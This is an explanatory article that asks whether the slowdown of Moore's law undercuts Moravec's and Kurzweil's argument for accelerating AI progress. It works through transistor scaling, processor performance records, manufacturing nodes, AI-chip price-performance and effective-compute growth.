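# Moore's law slowdown and the argument that AI progress will accelerate

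## The argument and the quantities behind it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a computer chip, or integrated circuit, doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, a chemist who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, described the trend in 1965. Computing has become much cheaper since then, and several writers have argued that because processors keep getting faster and memory keeps getting cheaper, machine intelligence will improve exponentially or faster. The best-known versions of this argument come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both wrote around the turn of the century.

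Ordinary processors have improved more slowly since then, and memory prices rose several-fold in 2025 and 2026, but AI kept improving. Whether these trends count against Moravec and Kurzweil depends on exactly what they claimed and how much of AI progress comes from chips.

### Moore's two papers

Moore's own claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about cost. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, so each gets cheaper. But a more crowded chip is also more likely to be faulty, and beyond some point the wasted chips push the cost per component back up. So at any given time there is a number of components per chip at which each one costs least. In 1965 that number was 50. Moore wrote that it had risen "at a rate of roughly a factor of two per year", and projected about 1,000 for 1970 and 65,000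 for 1975. His projection extended a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that chip complexity had approximately doubled every year since 1959. Those sixteen doublings made a factor of about 65,000. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into the same area. Together those account for a factor of about 640, leaving a factor of about 100 that Moore credited to cleverness in circuit and device design. Moore thought such cleverness could contribute perhaps another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow by the end of the decade to a rate that "might approximate a doubling every two years", which is what people usually mean by Moore's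 law today.

Neither paper makes any claim about intelligence, and speed is secondary in both. Moore pointed out in 1965 that smaller components can run faster for the same power per unit area. Engineers later called a precise form of this relationship Dennard scaling, and it held until about 2005. Until then, chips with more transistors also had faster ones, so Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, could count each doubling of transistors as a quadrupling of computing power.

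### From chips to machine intelligence

In the early 1970s Moravec was working on computer vision and concluded that the available mainframe was far too slow for even a basic version of it. He thought that hardware determined how fast AI advanced. His conclusion about the mainframe went against the orthodoxy of the field, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI research, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that AI lacked theory, jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

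Moravec (1998) later made the full case in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He argued that AI performance "tends to improve at the same pace" as researchers' access to faster machines, and tried to work out how many million instructions per second (MIPS) a machine would need to match the brain. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The human retina makes about a million such detections ten times a second, so matching it takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. Moravec also observed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and an estimate of the brain's storage based on its synapses gave the same ratio.

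Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI made little progress. Moravec argued that AI researchers never got that extra power. As grants shrank and research groups multiplied, the groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. In the 1960s, a few million dollars paid for a large fraction of 1 MIPS. By 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000, and AI programs were still running on about that much. Then the computing power available to each program began to double yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines started to read text and recognize speech.

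More computing power may not be the whole explanation, because the programs of the 1990s also used better methods. They learned from examples, while earlier programs followed hand-written rules, and the two causes can't be separated using this history alone. The history is also a problem for the simplest form of the argument. Computation got cheaper for thirty years, but AI hardly benefited because spending on each project's computer fell about as fast as the price of computation.

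Kurzweil widened the claim, arguing that the right measure to track is computing speed per dollar, whatever technology supplies it. Kurzweil plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. Moravec found a similar shortening in a chart of 150 computers. Integrated circuits, the chips that Moore's law describes, were the fifth technology in Kurzweil's series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In Kurzweil's account, each technology improves quickly, reaches its limits and is replaced by the next. Kurzweil expected this to happen to chips by 2019 at the latest, while computing continued to speed up. The slowdown of Moore's law therefore doesn't refute Kurzweil, who predicted it, but a lasting slowdown in computing speed per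 dollar across every kind of chip would.

Kurzweil was more careful about intelligence itself, calling hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most compelling way to get the software was to scan the human brain and copy its design, which is not how developers build AI today.

Put together, the argument has three steps:

1. Computation gets cheaper exponentially.
2. Cheaper computation yields more capable AI.
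3. The growth rate itself rises over time.

Price records can show whether computation is getting cheaper, but not whether AI improves as a result. Chess shows that the answer depends on how improvement is measured. In 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that the computing power and the algorithms behind chess programs had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, while the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, had risen in nearly a straight line. Felten took this as a sign of diminishing returns. He may be right, but that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. The same record is therefore a straight line in Elo points and an exponential in the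 odds of beating a fixed opponent. The claim that intelligence improves exponentially has no definite meaning without a specified measure.

### Exponential growth and acceleration

The common claim that AI progress will "accelerate exponentially" combines two different claims. A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor every year, as in the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The yearly additions get bigger, which feels like acceleration, but the factor is always 2, so the series forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors. Acceleration here means a rise in the growth rate itself. The series 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 accelerates because its factors are 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it bends upward on a logarithmic scale.

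Kurzweil's essay uses "accelerating" for both exponential growth and faster growth. Kurzweil first gives a formula for ordinary exponential growth, describing it as "'accelerating' (i.e., exponentially growing) returns". He then adds growing expenditure on computing, which produces what he calls double exponential growth, in which the growth rate also rises. Moravec distinguished the two by whether the line on the logarithmic chart was straight, for exponential growth, or curved upward, for anything faster.

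A straight line on a logarithmic chart, however steep, is evidence of exponential growth and against acceleration over the years it covers. Exponential growth can also be slow. Felten's example is a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but doesn't make its owner rich quickly.

To compare rates it helps to move between a yearly growth factor, g, and a doubling time:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

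Here ln is the natural logarithm. A factor of 2 per year gives a doubling time of one year. Moore's two-year doubling corresponds to a factor of about 1.41 per year, or 41% annual growth.

### Spending, chips and algorithms

AI developers use computation for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to get answers. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a number with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Sarah Constantin, writing in Asterisk magazine in 2023, broke it down as training time × number of processors × peak speed × utilization, where utilization is the share of time the processors spend calculating rather than waiting for data.

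If training time and utilization stay constant, training compute can grow only if developers spend more or each dollar buys more computing speed. Economists of AI call the computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar "price-performance". Training mostly uses AI chips, which are graphics processors and similar designs that do many simple calculations in parallel, so the price-performance of ordinary processors is only loosely relevant.

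Better methods and data are a separate source of growth. They raise algorithmic efficiency, which means a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 top-end chips to train in 2022. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, training it would take about 1,000 chips in 2024.

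*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the chain from investment to performance with two functions. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations *b* an investment of *i* dollars buys, *b = f_h(i)*. Algorithmic efficiency determines the performance *p* those operations produce, *p = f_a(b)*. Combining them gives *p = f_a(f_h(i))*, so performance can rise because investment rises, or because either function improves while investment stays flat. The paper uses "performance" for something directly measurable, such as a model's error on test data. Capabilities, such as writing working code, can appear more abruptly.

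To put the gains on one scale, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explain it with a thought experiment: take the methods of 2012, add nothing clever, and ask how many operations they would need to match a model of 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got 7.5 million. They also split the rise in compute into cheaper hardware and larger budgets, with more chips working in parallel. That leaves three factors:

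growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose, for illustration, that spending doubles each year, price-performance grows by a factor of 1.5, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 each year. If chips stop improving altogether, the price-performance factor drops to 1.

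| Made-up case | Spending | Price-performance | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three grow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 | 3.8 months |
| Chips stop improving | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.6 months |
| Chips and spending both stop | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7.6 months |

### What a chip slowdown changes

In this example, a complete halt in chip progress lengthens the doubling time of effective compute by less than a month. The loss compounds, so after five years effective compute has grown about 7,800-fold instead of 59,000-fold. Developers still reach 59,000-fold, but about 14 months later. Slower chips therefore need not stop AI progress, because price-performance is one of three factors and, with these numbers, the smallest.

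Relying on the other two also has limits. Doubling spending every year for ten years multiplies it by about 1,000, so a developer that starts at $1 billion a year would reach $1 trillion. Chips also matter for inference, which the formula leaves out.

A bigger worry is that the factors are not independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments use chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with an equation from the economics of ideas:

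dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

*A* is the multiplier that algorithms add to training compute, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As *A* rises, further gains get harder, and only a growing supply of experimental compute keeps the rate steady. In the earlier made-up case, total compute grows threefold a year (2 × 1.5), and so does algorithmic efficiency. If chips stall and experiments take a constant share of compute, compute only doubles each year, and in this model algorithmic growth also falls towards a doubling. At that rate, effective compute grows 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 times a year and doubles every six months, instead of every 4.6 months if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling.

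Scale can also link the factors. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical technique that saves about 10% in a small training run but makes a huge one four times as efficient. If training runs stop growing, AI companies won't get the full benefit of such techniques. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

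If the three annual growth factors are constant, their product is too, so progress follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart whether that product is 6 or 9. Showing that AI progress survived the chip slowdown therefore supports only continued exponential growth, not acceleration. For progress to accelerate, at least one factor has to keep rising by enough to outweigh any that fall. With chips stalled and spending doubling each year, the annual growth factor for algorithmic efficiency would have to rise from 3 to more than 4.5 just to beat the original combined factor of 9.

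The most likely source of such a rise is AI that does AI research, a feedback loop that does not need cheaper transistors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a November 2026 estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

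## Measurements of ordinary processors

When Moravec and Kurzweil wrote, almost all computing ran on central processing units (CPUs), general-purpose chips that work through a program's instructions largely in order. For about thirty years, each new generation of CPUs had more transistors, which were also faster and cheaper. After 2000 these three gains slowed, each at a different time.

### Dennard scaling

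A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge or discharge a small capacitance. Its switching power follows

power ∝ C × V² × f

where *C* is the capacitance, *V* the supply voltage and *f* the clock frequency, the number of cycles the chip runs through per second. In the early 1970s the engineer Robert Dennard worked out how to shrink transistors without overheating the chip. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, sets out the recipe for one generation, typically two years:

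1. Make every dimension 30% smaller. Each transistor then takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit.
2. Lower the supply voltage by 30% as well, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant.
3. Run the clock 43% faster, because each transistor now switches in 30% less time (1 / 0.7 = 1.43).

The capacitance also falls by 30%, so the power of each transistor changes by a factor of 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or about 0.49. A chip with twice as many transistors, each using about half the power, therefore uses about the same total power as before.

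Most of the saving comes from the voltage, because the formula squares it. González reports that voltage fell by only about 15% per generation in practice. With that figure in the formula, a chip with twice as many transistors uses about 45% more power. Chip makers long accepted such increases, and processor power rose about a hundredfold over the 1980s and 1990s. By the early 1990s, some chips gave off more heat per unit of area than the coil of a kitchen hot plate. Silicon has to stay below roughly 100 °C, so power could not keep rising, and it levelled off in the early 2000s.

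Leakage prevented supply voltages from continuing to fall. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and the supply voltage has to exceed that threshold by a safety margin, so lowering the supply voltage requires lowering the threshold. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns fully off, and current leaks through it even when idle. In transistors smaller than about 45 nanometres (billionths of a metre), leakage typically overtakes switching as the main use of power, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021). The threshold also depends on the thickness of the insulating layer under the gate. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) puts the practical minimum for that layer at several atoms, which chip makers had already reached. It also reports that supply voltages had settled between 0.5 and 2 volts.

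If voltage stays constant, the power of each transistor is multiplied by 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, which is about 1. The smaller transistor therefore uses as much power as before at the higher clock speed, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat.

### Clock speed and multi-core chips

Clock speed was the first measure to stop rising. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at 740,000 cycles per second, and by the mid-2000s processors ran at several billion. Asterisk dates the plateau to 2004 and *Bridging the Band Gap* to 2006. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives power as the main reason, and calls further increases in power questionable "from an economic perspective". Faster clocks were physically possible, but few people wanted to pay for the electricity and cooling.

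*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) seems to contradict the other measurements. It found that most generations of chips used a steady 1.2 to 1.8 watts per square millimetre, as Dennard scaling predicts, and that clock speeds were still rising slowly. But steady power per area in finished products is weak evidence that Dennard scaling still held, because designers can also keep it steady by slowing chips down or keeping parts of them switched off ("dark silicon"). The paper attributes a growing share of the steadiness to such techniques.

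With clock speeds stuck, manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Several slow cores at low voltage can do the same work as one fast core for less energy, provided the work divides easily. Many programs don't divide easily. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from running the rest in parallel. If that part takes a share *s* of the original time and *N* cores split the rest, then

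speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

A program that is 5% sequential runs about 9 times faster on 16 cores than on one, and at most 20 times faster on any number of cores.

### Single-thread performance

Single-thread performance is the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions, called a thread. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), a chapter in John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, is the usual source for its history. The chapter charts scores on a standard set of test programs. The chart shows growth speeding up in 1986, when designers found better ways to organize processors. By 2003, processors were about 25 times as fast as they would have been at the earlier rate.

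Estimates of annual growth in processor performance after 2003 vary a lot. González, drawing on Hennessy and Patterson, gives 22%. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports that Bill Dally of the chip designer Nvidia had predicted 19% but later put the actual figure closer to 5%. Patterson's abstract for a 2018 talk at an O'Reilly conference on AI gives 3% for the previous year.

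| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1980s | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| After 2003, González | 22% | 3.5 years |
| After 2004, Dally | about 5% | 14 years |
| Year before Patterson's 2018 talk | 3% | 23 years |

The periods covered by the González and Dally estimates overlap for most of a decade, so differences in the years covered can't explain the whole gap. The estimates probably measure somewhat different things, and better compilers and larger on-chip memories can also raise benchmark scores. But all the estimates show a sharp slowdown. Ten years of growth at 52% a year multiplies speed by 66, compared with 7 at 22% and 1.6 at 5%.

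Dennard scaling explains only part of this. Manufacturing and chip design had contributed about equally to the earlier gains, according to González, and the design ideas also ran into diminishing returns. These ideas included guessing which instructions would come next and starting on them early, and running instructions out of order when they didn't depend on each other. Pollack's rule, a long-standing rule of thumb, is that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its area, so doubling the transistors in a core makes it only about 40% faster.

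Growth in the series also accelerated from 22% to 52% a year, and the faster rate lasted about 17 years. An extrapolation made in 2000 would have been badly wrong about the next decade, even though it used good data.

### Transistors per chip

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing for much longer. The newest evidence comes from a database of CPUs and graphics processors that Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, built with Neil Thompson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) previewed the results of an October talk and wrote that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The key graph shows the geometric mean of the transistor counts of each year's CPUs from 1975 to 2025, with a fitted line and, for comparison, a doubling every two years. MIT opened the database to the public on November 17 (Koomey,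 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

A yearly mean describes a typical processor, so if manufacturers release more small, cheap chips, the mean can fall behind Moore's law even while the largest chips keep pace with it. A single line fitted to fifty years gives the average growth rate over the whole period, so it can show that growth was slower than a doubling every two years, but not when the shortfall began.

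*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated statistical exercise by The Stochastic Parrot, used different data and got a result more favourable to Moore's law. It analysed Wikipedia's table of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026 and found a doubling time of 2.12 years. The doubling time was 2.08 years before the middle year of the data and 2.44 years after it, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16).

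This contradicts Koomey less than it seems to. The confidence interval for the doubling time over the whole period is 2.05 to 2.20 years, which excludes Moore's two years. Over fifty years, a doubling time of 2.12 years leaves a chip with a bit over a third of the transistors it would have at Moore's rate. The later data also scatter so widely around the fitted line that a real slowdown could go undetected. The claim that transistor counts have grown more slowly than Moore's rate is therefore well supported, but it is plainly wrong to say that their growth has stopped.

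### Cost per transistor

Moore's 1965 paper was about cost, and by that standard the record is much worse. According to estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies, published in Asterisk, cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28-nanometre generation and had climbed back to about its 2005 level by the 3-nanometre generation. These estimates come from one firm, and manufacturers don't publish the costs needed to check them. In lecture slides, Hennessy (2020) shows cost per transistor still falling, but more slowly.

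Chip makers accepted part of this as a tradeoff. Chenming Hu invented the FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin so that the gate can control leakage better. In a book extract published in Chinese, Hu (2026) recalls guessing that the rule of rapidly falling cost per transistor could change. Hu reasoned that the world needed smaller, faster transistors that used less energy, even if manufacturing costs fell more slowly. The FinFET kept heat under control and let transistor counts keep doubling.

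Cheaper transistors are a means to cheaper computation, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts tried to measure directly (Grace, 2017). Grace used benchmark records and the theoretical speed of graphics processors. Computing per dollar had been growing 78% a year, or tenfold about every four years, but by 2017 it was growing 21% a year, or tenfold about every twelve. Grace called the data a mess and the conclusion tentative. If it's right, the first step of the argument still held in 2017, but computing was getting cheaper much more slowly.

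### The newest manufacturing generation

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Its newest generation in volume production is N2 (2-nanometre), which it began producing in the last quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* gives N2's design targets as 10–15% more speed at equal power, or 25–30% less power at equal speed, compared with N3E, a version of the 3-nanometre generation.

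TSMC's own figures are consistent with this. The abstract on TSMC's *Logic* page lists 15% more speed or 30% less power, the top of both ranges. Elsewhere TSMC reports that N2P, a refined version of N2 that is 5% faster, is 18% faster than N3E. Dividing 1.18 by 1.05 gives a speed gain of about 12% for N2 itself, in the middle of the range.

The table compares N2 with earlier and planned generations, using figures from TSMC and from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*. "Logic" density covers only the circuits that calculate, while "chip" density covers a typical mix of circuits.

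| Generation | Compared with | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | up to +30% | −55% | 3× (logic) |
| N3E | N5 | +18% | −34% | 1.3× (chip) |
| N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | over 1.15× (chip) |
| A16, planned for 2026 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to 1.1× (chip) |
| A14, planned for 2028 | N2 | up to +15% | up to −30% | over 1.2× (logic) |

The customer has to choose between the speed gain and the power saving. Under Dennard scaling, the same circuit would have run 43% faster and also used half the power. Density growth has slowed the most. N3E entered production in 2023, so the 15% gain took a little over two years. At that rate, density doubles roughly every twelve years. Transistor counts can grow faster than that only if chips get larger or manufacturers join several chips in one package.

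On-chip memory is one reason for the weak density figures. Processors keep the data they need most often in static random-access memory (SRAM), whose cells have become hard to shrink. N2 fits about 38 million bits of SRAM into a square millimetre, or 0.026 square micrometres per bit, including the surrounding wiring. Logic circuits became up to 1.2 times as dense in N2, but the whole chip became only about 1.15 times as dense. If logic fills half of the chip, the memory and other circuits in the other half became only about 1.1 times as dense.

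Some accounts report much larger gains in energy efficiency. Gianfagna (2024), in *TSMC Unveils the World's Most Advanced Logic Technology at IEDM*, repeats a figure of more than 140-fold since the 28-nanometre generation. This is hard to reconcile with TSMC's other figures. The power savings from N16 to N2, including the 30% listed for N5, multiply to a gain of about sevenfold, so the single step from 28 nanometres to N16 would have to provide another twentyfold. The 140-fold figure probably also includes improvements in chip design or density.

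### Physical and economic limits

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Today's chips operate at less than a million times this minimum, according to Newsroom America's summary of an October article, *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026). Under the historical trend known as Koomey's law, energy efficiency doubled every 1.57 years. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would take about 31 years.

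Conventional silicon chips will reach their efficiency limit sooner, though estimates differ. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum at about 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, so a chip that now uses 10⁻¹² could improve tenfold. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated that efficiency could improve another 50- to 1,000-fold, which would take 9 to 16 years at the historical rate. Ordinary servers have improved more slowly, by a factor of 6.4 between 2015 and 2023, according to a study that Hu cites. At that pace, the same improvement would take 17 to 30 years.

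The limits on transistor size are closer. Below a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, heat can randomly switch a silicon transistor on and off, and a 2023 article in Asterisk predicted that the industry would reach that length by 2030. (The gates on chips with names such as "2-nanometre" are longer than the names suggest.) Chip makers also print circuits with light, which cannot resolve features much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's planning roadmap, expected that method to reach its limit around 2029. Progress could continue after both dates, because other materials allow shorter gates and manufacturers can stack transistors in layers.

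Economic limits took hold much earlier than physical ones. The price of a transistor levelled off in 2011 because each new generation needed more expensive equipment and, economists have found, a growing research effort. A company can still buy denser chips by paying more. The limit on cost therefore matters most to the argument about cheap computation and least to a developer with an enormous budget.

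### Whether Moore's law is dead

Whether progress in processors has slowed depends on what is measured. Clock speeds have stalled while transistor counts are still growing exponentially, so anyone can choose a measure that supports either conclusion.

However, the objection does little to support the original argument. That argument starts from cheap computation, and the series that most closely track the cost of computation are among those that slowed most. Growth in transistor counts slowed least, but extra transistors speed up a program only if they can work on it at the same time, which they mostly can't for a word processor. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that chips can do in parallel, so AI benefits much more from the growth in transistor counts than most software does.

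In his talk, Koomey pointed to smaller switches and the "top of the computing stack" as sources of further gains. The quoted phrase refers to *There's plenty of room at the top*, a 2020 article in *Science* by Charles Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues about software, algorithms and chip architecture. A faster clock used to speed up every program without any work by programmers. Gains at the top require people to rewrite software or design chips for particular tasks, and Koomey expects them to require changes in organization and business models too. That effort is most worthwhile where a huge amount of computing goes into one kind of calculation, as in AI.

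## Price and performance records of AI chips

After clock speeds stalled, AI chips kept getting faster, partly because a neural network's multiplications can run in parallel. Most of them are steps in matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers. To compute each entry in the product of two matrices, the chip multiplies a row of the first by a column of the second, number by number, and adds up the results. No entry in the product depends on another, so a chip can compute thousands at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) already suited this work, because drawing an image means repeating the same simple calculation for millions of pixels.

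### Specialized circuits and shorter numbers

Arithmetic accounts for only a small share of an ordinary processor. In Hennessy's 2026 Stanford slides, computing makes up 21% of an Intel core, compared with 33% for on-chip memory and 30% for control circuits.

Control also takes a lot of energy on a GPU. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers it needs, but only 1.5 to multiply two 16-bit numbers and add a third. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that carry out 64 multiplications and 64 additions on small matrices in response to a single instruction. The arithmetic for that instruction takes 110 picojoules and the fetching still takes 30, so the energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.

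Shorter numbers also save energy. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. By Dally's figures, going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers cuts the energy of a multiplication by a factor of 3.4 and the circuit's area by a factor of 4.7. Shorter numbers are less precise, and four bits can represent only 16 different values. To reduce the loss of precision, Nvidia's 4-bit format gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor. According to Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, the result is about as accurate as a 6-bit format.

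### Where Nvidia's gains came from

In 2023 Dally calculated that inference on a single Nvidia chip had become 1,000 times faster in ten years, and broke the gain down by source. A lecture published in 2026 extends the comparison to twelve years and reports a 5,000-fold gain.

| Source of gain | Ten years | Twelve years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more at once | 12.5× | about 13× (implied by the total) |
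| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros ("sparsity") | 2× | 2× |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | none | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Smaller transistors contributed a factor of only 3 in twelve years, or about 10% a year, which fits the slow progress in manufacturing. Dally's other figures are less certain. He credits each halving of number length with up to a fourfold gain, which matches the drop in the energy needed for a multiplication, but the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip only doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If each halving counts as a doubling, shorter formats account for a factor of 4 in the first total instead of 16, and the other sources must account for more.

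Most of these gains can't be repeated. Chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones, and the length can be halved only twice more before it reaches a single bit. Fetching instructions now adds about 11% to a GPU's energy use, so eliminating it would save roughly a tenth of the energy. A GPU can contain more pieces of silicon, but each one costs money, so adding them raises speed per chip far more than speed per dollar.

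The factor of 2 for sparsity was mostly theoretical. The chip can skip half the multiplications if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero. To get that pattern, developers had to remove parts of a model and retrain it. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) write in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that "nobody used it".

Dally has further ideas, such as storing numbers as logarithms, which gives a smaller worst-case rounding error than a floating-point format of the same length. A 4-bit test chip from Nvidia reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for an H100 using 8-bit numbers. But the test chip covered only 0.153 square millimetres and ran at very low voltage, so a full-size product would probably achieve much less. NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's view that each new processor needs newly invented ingredients, not just smaller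 transistors.

### Why the growth rates differ

Published growth rates for AI chips range from about 30% to 140% a year. The main series measure different things:

| Series | Chips | Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed per dollar | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of these, used for AI research | 32-bit speed per dollar | 40% | 2.07 years |
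| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | about two-thirds of these | 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Speed × number length, per dollar | 49% | 1.7 years |

The research group Epoch AI built its 2022 dataset from GPUs of every kind, including gaming cards, and counted each model once regardless of how many units it sold. The GPUs that AI researchers used improved somewhat faster than the dataset as a whole, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

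*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the type of chip that does most AI work. Its headline doubling time of 1.43 years is for speed, not price-performance. Speed grew 62% a year, but launch prices rose about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' 16-bit series also includes two of Dally's one-off gains. The first is the addition of 16-bit circuits, which Nvidia's chips lacked before 2016, so the series uses 32-bit speeds for earlier years. The second is Tensor Cores, which arrived in 2017. Together these raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Later Epoch studies tracked Tensor Cores separately and found that 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year. The two groups' estimates of growth in 32-bit speed per dollar are close, at 31% and 30% a year.

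The highest figure, 138% a year, comes from "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In its 2024 version, Nvidia reports a gain of about 1,000 times in eight years, from a 2016 chip using 16-bit numbers to a 2024 chip that uses 4-bit numbers and skips zeros. If each halving of number length doubles speed and skipping zeros doubles it again, the like-for-like gain is about 130 times. That is still a doubling every 1.1 years, though the comparison starts just before Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores.

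Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of each year's fastest Nvidia GPU, measured as 16-bit speed per watt, grew 55% a year (doubling every 1.57 years), about twice the rate for ordinary servers. Speed grew even faster, so the rated power of these GPUs rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

### Price-performance from 2023 to 2025

A list of chip models shows what was for sale, but not what AI companies bought. Epoch AI addressed this in 2026 by weighting each chip by its sales:

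performance per dollar = Σ (speed × bits × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

Here "bits" means the length of the numbers. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long gets the same score, so shorter formats alone don't raise it. Even so, performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The series has only twelve quarterly points, and the estimate depends on the method used. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40%.

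Growth in performance per dollar was also very uneven. It was 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose the H100 at a nearly constant price. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, went on sale, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the new chips. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips accounted for about four-fifths of the spending in the dataset.

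A product cycle explains the jump from 6% to 100% a year better than acceleration does. Price-performance rises in steps, and three years of data contain one large step. Evidence of acceleration would be steps that get larger or closer together over several generations. Epoch's annual growth rates of 33% for 2006–2021 and 49% for 2023–2025 don't show acceleration either, because the two series cover different chips and measure speed differently.

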